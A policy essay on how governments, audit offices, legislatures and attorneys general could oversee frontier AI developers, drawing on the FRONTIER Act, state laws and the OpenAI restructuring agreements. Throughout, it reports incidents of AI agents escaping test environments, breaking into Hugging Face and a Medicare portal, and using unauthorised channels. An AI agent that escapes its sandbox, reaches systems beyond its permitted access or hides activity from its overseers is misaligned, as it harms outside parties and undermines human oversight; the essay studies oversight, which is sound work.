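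On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. In one case, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

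Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This slightly weakens the argument from compulsion, because the power to force a company to answer helps only if the regulator knows what to ask and the company knows the answer. Inspectors with continuing access to the logs might find an incident that neither had noticed.

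By the end of November, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the office to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. Four months is too short to call the system a failure, and Virkkunen says enforcement always begins with requests for information.

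### Testing by agreement

Other governments have built testing bodies with little or no power to compel anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry and has no statute of its own. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. In December 2025, the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. An examiner without legal powers can therefore still produce findings that embarrass the companies.

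The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department set it up in 2023 and gave it its current name in June 2025. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In 2025, it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

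Cooperation may work so well in such cases because the company wants to know about the flaw. A developer might be more guarded with a tester who could fine it. But a developer can end a voluntary arrangement just when the results become awkward.

New York is giving a state office more authority. The Paypers reports that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will carry out the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, from 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Companies that break the law face penalties. A spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

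DIGIT will work with a new research centre at Binghamton, a state university, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. This could solve part of the staffing problem, since a university can employ researchers who would not join a regulator. But New York's law mainly requires disclosure, so the centre may be able to test only publicly available products unless developers offer it more access.

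| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel a developer? | Published budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes, to provide information and access to models | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of a ministry | No | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department decision | No | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2024, under its earlier name |
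| New York's DIGIT | Carries out the RAISE Act | Developers must register, publish frameworks and report incidents | None given in reports of the launch |
| Binghamton centre | State university centre | No | $55 million in donations and capital |

The British institute appears to have far more money for testing than its American counterpart, although most of the leading developers are American. A voluntary body with good staff may learn more than a regulator that has strong powers but lacks the staff to use them. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

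### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, including those below the financial thresholds for the bill's audits. An order would also apply to later versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, to new models trained largely on the model's outputs.

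The Secretary alone decides whether to issue an order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot block the order, and Congress is notified within three days but does not vote. Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

An order starts as provisional, and the Secretary can issue it on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to rule. The order expires on 15 April at the latest, so a Secretary who uses all the time allowed for the hearing would have five days to replace it with a final order. The Secretary could not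 issue another provisional order on the same facts.

A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time. A developer that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could hear constitutional challenges to a provisional order but could not otherwise review it until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A company could therefore lose six weeks of business without an ordinary court hearing. That would be a serious harm if the Secretary was wrong, but delaying a justified shutdown for six weeks of argument would be much worse.

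The section gives the Secretary no inspectors and no separate power to demand records. The Secretary would have to rely on evidence from licensed assessors, incident reports, whistleblowers or the developer itself. Developers too small to need an assessor could be the hardest to judge. An emergency power is much more useful to an official who already has people examining the models.

### Pay, politics and capture

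A government inspectorate would have to compete with AI developers for staff. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but well below what leading developers pay experienced researchers. Some people will accept less money for public work, and a government can offer access to several companies' models, which no single developer can match. These advantages may be enough to recruit a good team of 100, but probably not enough to put permanent staff inside every developer.

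The small pool of experts also makes capture more likely. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of Ziosi's co-authors has moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. A member of the paper's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an inspector who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

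Political direction is a harder problem because the Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could ignore a danger at a friendly company or find one at a rival. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and court reviews protect developers from unjustified orders, but they don't help the public if the Secretary refuses to issue a justified one. No other official could act on the same ground, so that refusal would be final within the federal government.

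The European Commission is political too. It negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies it supervises, so a large fine could strain diplomatic relations. An inspectorate with a fixed-term head and a protected budget, as INTOSAI recommends for public auditors, would be better able to resist political pressure. Neither the AI Office nor the proposed Under Secretary has that protection.

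### When the regulator has already approved the product

An inspectorate that approves a model must judge its own work if it later has to decide whether the model is dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly this can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, partly because it cannot employ enough specialists itself. Roughly 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, supervised by an FAA office of about 45.

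The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. In October 2018, a MAX crashed off Indonesia after MCAS repeatedly forced the plane's nose down.

The FAA warned pilots how to respond but did not ground the aircraft. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and others had done so.

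It is hard to prove that the earlier approval made the agency slower to act, but grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting that something had gone wrong with the certificate. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict, because the Under Secretary would both license assessors and advise on whether models they had passed needed emergency orders. In Europe, the Commission may close a case after accepting a developer's commitments, but its rules at least let it reopen proceedings if the commitments fail, the developer gave misleading information or the risk changes significantly.

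Aviation partly remedies this problem by having a separate body investigate crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board does not certify aircraft, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. An AI inspectorate could likewise leave the investigation of serious incidents to a body that has no role in approvals.

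The problem of unreported changes applies even more directly to AI, because developers alter their models far more often than Boeing alters an aircraft. An approval would have to lapse when the developer made a significant change, and the inspectorate would need enough staff of its own to notice one. A crash estimate like the FAA's would be harder to make for AI, because the FAA could draw on decades of flight records and accident investigations, and AI has nothing similar yet.

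## The case for legislatures and their audit offices

A state audit office does not approve AI models, so after an accident it would have no earlier approval to defend. Unlike a private auditor, it earns nothing from the companies it might examine, and unlike an inspectorate, it does not answer to ministers. Its head usually serves a long fixed term, one of the protections in the Mexico Declaration, and reports to elected legislators, who can publicly question the people involved.

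An audit office could examine the government's overseers as well as the companies. If the Commerce Secretary ignored warnings about a friendly company's model instead of using the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, an auditor who reported to Congress could obtain those warnings from the department and publish how officials handled them. An inspector employed by the department would find that much harder.

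Very few people have proposed giving a state audit office mandatory audit authority over AI developers, so the case for audit offices rests mostly on their record in other fields. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan, would have the GAO study the private assessors, not the developers. In Australia, a parliamentary committee chaired by the Labor MP Jo Briskey wants a permanent committee on AI but would leave the technical work to independent evaluators. In the UK, the House of Commons business committee wants a new regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

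Audit offices can also come under political pressure. The president appoints the head of the GAO with the Senate's consent, and in 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the office's budget by about half, although Congress did not enact the cut. UN DESA reports that audit offices worldwide seem to have been losing independence.

### Mandates that follow public money

The main legal obstacle is that an audit office's powers usually cover only the use of public money. It can see the documents of ministries, public bodies and sometimes the people and firms they pay, but not those of a developer funded by subscriptions and investors.

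But governments do buy AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most negotiated federal contracts let the GAO examine records that directly relate to the contract, though the rules vary with the type of agreement. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), a case about medicines sold to the government at fixed prices, the Supreme Court read this right narrowly. The GAO could see records of direct costs but generally not those of research, marketing or administration. On that reading, a contract to supply a chatbot to the army would not give the GAO access to the developer's safety research budget.

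British law grants a similar right. Under a 2003 order, the Comptroller and Auditor General can see relevant documents held by contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients when auditing a department's accounts. This access helps an auditor trace a payment but not examine the rest of the company.

Congress went further during the financial crisis. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies, and required the GAO to report on the programme at least every 60 days. At first, the GAO had access mainly to the programme's own records and staff. In 2009 Congress extended that access to any organisation taking part, including its employees and outside accountants. The GAO could then question a private bank's staff, but only to review how the rescue was working.

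The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a more useful exception because it funds itself rather than relying on money voted by Congress. A 1978 law lets the GAO audit it but excludes monetary policy decisions and dealings with foreign central banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered a one-off audit of the Fed's emergency lending. The GAO's 2011 report recommended stronger policies on conflicts of interest and on hiring contractors without competition.

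Congress can therefore base an audit on what a body does and exclude decisions it does not want auditors to second-guess. An AI law could let auditors examine a developer's security and incident records but not its choice of products. Still, the Federal Reserve is a public institution, and having the GAO audit a private company that has taken no public money would be a bigger step.

Even with such a law, the GAO could not take enforcement action, such as fining a developer or halting a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive powers to the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, because Congress can remove that official. The GAO could probably examine a developer and report to Congress. It could also subpoena the developer's records, since existing law lets it subpoena records that a statute has given it access to.

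### Auditing the assessors' market

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would give the GAO the narrower job of reporting each year on the market for licensed IVOs. Under the July House text, the GAO would identify threats to the IVOs' independence from the AI industry and recommend changes to law or policy. The report would go to the commerce committees of both chambers.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study mergers among the big accounting firms. In 2003 the GAO reported that four firms audited more than 78 per cent of US public companies. With a similar study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), the GAO could warn Congress early if every large developer depended on the same two IVOs.

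But section 7 gives the GAO no access to the IVOs' files. Elsewhere, the bill requires developers and IVOs to show unredacted assessments and the evidence behind them to the Under Secretary and the attorney general, but it doesn't mention the GAO. The GAO could ask the Commerce Department for the assessments it holds, because the GAO's general powers cover federal agencies. To read an IVO's drafts or interview its staff, the GAO would depend on the IVO's goodwill, and an IVO that had softened a finding to keep a client would be unlikely to volunteer the earlier version. Adding a sentence that gives the GAO the same access as the Under Secretary would close most of this gap.

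### Do state audits change behaviour?

Some of the best evidence on government audits comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken's study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others had the usual chance of about 4 per cent of being audited.

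After the villages built the roads, engineers dug into them to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. About 28 per cent of the spending was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit, compared with about 19 per cent in villages that had.

The certainty of an audit prevented almost a third of the losses. Relatives of project leaders were more likely to get paid work on the audited roads, so some officials seem to have found another way to benefit. The auditors also tended to find procedural faults instead of evidence that would support a prosecution, which may explain why so much money still went missing.

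*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, looked at the longer-term effects of audits in Brazil. In 2003, the federal government began picking municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so the researchers could compare places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time.

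Avis and colleagues found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The effect on corruption was smaller than the one Olken found, which was 8 percentage points of total spending. Using a model of how mayors behave, Avis and colleagues attributed most of the 8 per cent fall to consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. If they are right, an audit office that could only publish its findings on AI developers might achieve little unless somebody else took the companies to court.

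Neither study tested an auditor who answers to a legislature. The Indonesian agency reports to the president, and the Brazilian auditors belonged to the federal executive. The results support state auditing in general, and supporters of a government inspectorate could cite them just as fairly.

The studies also concerned officials who handled public money, and the auditors could find out what a load of sand should cost. The results carry over best to simple promises by an AI developer, such as setting aside a fixed amount of computing time for safety research. They provide very little evidence about whether an auditor could tell that a model is safe, or whether a developer would make it safer because an audit was coming.

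### Government algorithms

Audit offices have begun to examine AI, mainly when governments use it. In 2021 the GAO published a framework for auditing AI systems that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The same year, it reported that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside facial recognition systems their employees were using. The GAO could establish this without advanced testing, by asking each agency for a list.

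The Netherlands Court of Audit went into more technical detail in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. Only three met all of its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked whether their system for predicting crime was biased.

The Dutch auditors had access to the algorithms because public bodies used them, and most were far simpler than a frontier model. To test a frontier model, an audit office would have to hire specialists or borrow them from a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Its own staff would be more useful for finding out who approved a release and what happened to the objections.

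Audit offices have also learned to audit against promises that are not legally binding, which is a practical precedent for auditing a developer's voluntary safety commitments. UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 without a legal duty to meet them. UN DESA describes how IDI, which trains public auditors, then helped 73 audit offices examine how well their governments had prepared to meet the goals. The auditors could do this partly because many governments had written the goals into their own plans.

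### OpenAI before an Australian committee

A legislature can also investigate through its own committees, which are not limited to examining public spending. In Australia, one such committee questioned OpenAI about a break-in at a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The company discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public.

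Australia's Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported that the committee wanted to hear from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman declined and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee can summon people within the country, but it has no practical way to enforce a summons in California.

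The hearing on 6 October still produced useful information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon apologised and agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon also said the company had increased the share of its computing power used for alignment (making models do what people intend) to a "low double-digit percentage". A committee without auditors cannot check that figure or find out what the company counted towards it.

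According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the 12 members that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He also supported mandatory incident reporting.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called it disappointing that the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh gave evidence two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied them (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). An audit office could help members prepare such questions. The UK's Public Accounts Committee usually works from a National Audit Office report, but the Australian members had no auditor's report on OpenAI.

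Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October, soon after the hearing, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies. On 10 November the government announced that frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), says the government described these measures as aligned with the committee's early advice.

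The committee deserves only part of the credit, because government agencies had also carried out a rapid review of the breach. Ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* (2026), an Albanian report based on Reuters. Some need further study before becoming law, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

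The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations and calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Parliament's public accounts committee had already asked for a permanent AI committee in a report on the government's own use of AI, announced in March 2025 (Parliament of Australia, *List of recommendations*; Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). Another inquiry, by the Senate, reported in November 2024, but the government did not table its response until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). The Medicare breach probably did more to speed up the latest response than any change in how parliament follows up its reports.

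Parliament had more success getting documents from the government than from OpenAI. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the government's own delays. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it. The papers came from the government's files, so they could not show what OpenAI's managers had said to each other between August and September.

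The committee was also not fully separate from the government. Its chair belonged to the governing party, and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the October letter. An auditor-general who decides what goes into a report would be less exposed to such pressure.

### Letters from Congress

American congressional committees have stronger powers over American companies, because they can subpoena people and documents when they need information to make laws. In OpenAI's case, they began with letters. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face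 incident*.

Hawley had good reasons not to rely on the existing account. Researchers from two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The researchers did not establish when OpenAI found out, or review how it investigated. Hawley also pointed out that they could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. An auditor with a legal right of access could have investigated these gaps.

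OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to its completed investigation and report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members had earlier set a 24 August deadline for internal incident logs and received only some of them, a week late.

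By early December, no Senate subpoena or hearing appears to have followed Hawley's letter. Law enforcers moved faster. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic later that month, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

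Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of Congress in January, and his successor may have other priorities. A GAO team running the same investigation would keep its staff and files after the election, and could go back to OpenAI a year later to check what had changed.

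## The case for attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by early September 2026, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena about four weeks later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, while Congress was still writing letters to it, and he needed no new agency or statute to do so.

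Every American state has an attorney general, and most states elect theirs. Attorneys general enforce laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, which apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. They can generally demand documents before filing a case, sue over false statements, and ask a judge to order a company to change its conduct. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws. They argued that states must be able to use their existing laws as well as write new ones, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

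An attorney general could certify in advance that an act is lawful, as the Texas attorney general does with bonds. They could also investigate a company they suspect of breaking the law, or sue one after someone else's audit has found a breach. None of these is quite the same as auditing, because an auditor examines an organisation whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing.

### What the state laws provide

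California, New York and Illinois all rely on their attorneys general to sue under their AI laws, but none of those laws requires the attorney general to approve a model before release. In California and New York, incident reports go to other state offices, so the attorney general may hear of a problem first from a whistleblower or the press. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general.

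The Illinois attorney general receives the redacted audit reports, and also receives incident reports within 72 hours, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The redactions might remove the evidence needed to prove a breach, but the developer must keep the full report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a prosecutor would know what to ask for. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so an audit report that the office ignores may have no legal consequences.

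| Law | What reaches the attorney general | Who can sue | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whistleblowers' reports | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No routine audit reports | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Incident reports and redacted audit reports | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
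| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Redacted audit and assessment reports, plus incident reports for states that opt in | Federal attorney general and states that opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

### How states would join in under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports, roughly quarterly summaries of the risks from models used internally, and redacted copies of audits and assessments. The Under Secretary for AI Security may write procedures for this.

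One clause could be read as giving states the full assessment too, but the clause on unredacted access names only the Under Secretary and the federal attorney general. A state that thought a developer had blacked out too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, and that review could take 30 days.

A licensed assessor that found a breach of the bill's rules on assessments could refer it to the federal attorney general and every state attorney general who had opted in, but would not have to. An assessor with only one or two clients would have a good reason not to refer one. The bill has no similar referral procedure for the auditors who check compliance each year.

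Attorneys general could sue a very large developer for failing to hire an assessor, withholding access or missing a reporting deadline. They could also sue a developer that broke its own safety framework. But the bill sets no penalty simply for having safeguards that an assessor considers inadequate. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the list of punishable breaches omits the duty to keep assessment records but includes the subsection on state opt-ins, which places no duty on developers.

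Federal cases would take priority over state ones. Suppose Illinois opts in and wants to sue a developer for hiding an incident and publishing its audit report late. Before suing, Illinois must, if feasible, send the federal government written notice and a copy of its complaint. The federal attorney general may join the case. If the federal attorney general later files a separate case about the hidden incident, the court must pause that part of Illinois's case, but the claim about the late report can continue. If the federal case comes first, no state may sue the developer over the same violations until that case ends.

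This rule would spare developers from fighting the same case in many courts. But a federal government that wanted to protect a company could pause a state's case by filing a weak one of its own. The state's claim would resume only if a court dismissed the federal claim without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might permanently end the state's claim.

The July text barred states from imposing new duties on developers but did not affect general laws, so attorneys general would have kept their main existing powers over deceptive companies.

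### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

Attorneys general have already used charity law to negotiate safety commitments with one frontier developer, OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control.

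Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half.

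OpenAI changed its plan under this pressure. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders, and the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI and California set out the terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings secured similar commitments and announced the next day that she did not object to the restructuring.

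The commitments mostly settle who makes safety decisions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must have an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same regular information as its directors. OpenAI also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others but did not specify how.

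An auditor could easily check whether Kolter had joined the company's board, but would find it much harder to establish whether the directors had ignored shareholders' interests when they discussed a release in private. The California agreement contains no minimum for safety spending and no test that a model must pass.

California must receive 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to any of these changes:

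- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or another material cut in the rights of its special shares
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's corporate governance. OpenAI must also notify California before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but the agreement sets no notice period. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

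OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. Jennings's office will monitor the company quarterly alongside Bonta's, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025).

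The agreement gives California officials no general right to inspect logs, interview engineers or test models, and the clause on experts does not cover safety incidents. An auditor with only these rights would depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose at the meetings.

The California agreement has no end date, and both sides must consent in writing to end it. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes. However, the nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds its special shares, and its board can decide to give them up. Bonta's office would probably receive 21 days' notice of that decision, but the agreement does not give it a veto.

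Bonta's decision not to object was a kind of certification, and he protected himself by making it conditional. He relied on information from OpenAI, and the agreement binds him only if OpenAI disclosed all facts material to his review. This is much safer than a final certificate like the one for Texas bonds, because a developer knows far more about its own risks than the official who approves its plans.

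Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* called the governance protections "modest but meaningful", but described the removal of limits on investors' profits as an enormous loss for the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

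A scholar of nonprofits later found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax form released in November 2025, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The agreement protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so rewording it in the tax form may not have breached the agreement.

### California goes to court

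The Hugging Face attack happened less than nine months after the agreement. Quarterly meetings were unlikely to stop an attack that lasted two and a half days, and the agreement set no deadline for reporting attacks. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026).

California then sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

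The financial penalties could be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

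80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and the rest of the suit could cost the company much more. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

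Other states have sued OpenAI under general laws over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation of the state's deceptive practices law. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from the chatbot before California filed its case.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers at the federal level. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic let it compare internal records with public promises, though they don't establish that either company broke the law. A company that promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may have deceived its customers.

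The FTC can also require companies to answer questions for a study, even when it suspects no violation. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies, including OpenAI, to learn how they tested companion chatbots. Such a study is closer to an audit than an ordinary investigation is, but the FTC chooses when to run one and has no duty to repeat it each year.

The FTC can also require outside audits as part of a settlement. Its 2012 order against Facebook required independent assessments of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order. A law enforcer can therefore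 get an audit without a new statute, but it still needs a competent auditor and a good standard.

### Delay, politics and technical skill

Attorneys general mostly act after something has gone wrong, though they can then move quickly. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent, having announced an investigation earlier that week (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). But the images were already spreading. Reports from auditors would help attorneys general learn of a danger in time to seek a court order that could prevent the harm.

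A subpoena can also be slow, because if the company objects, the attorney general may have to ask a judge to enforce it. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. An inspector who already had access to the logs could have avoided much of this dispute.

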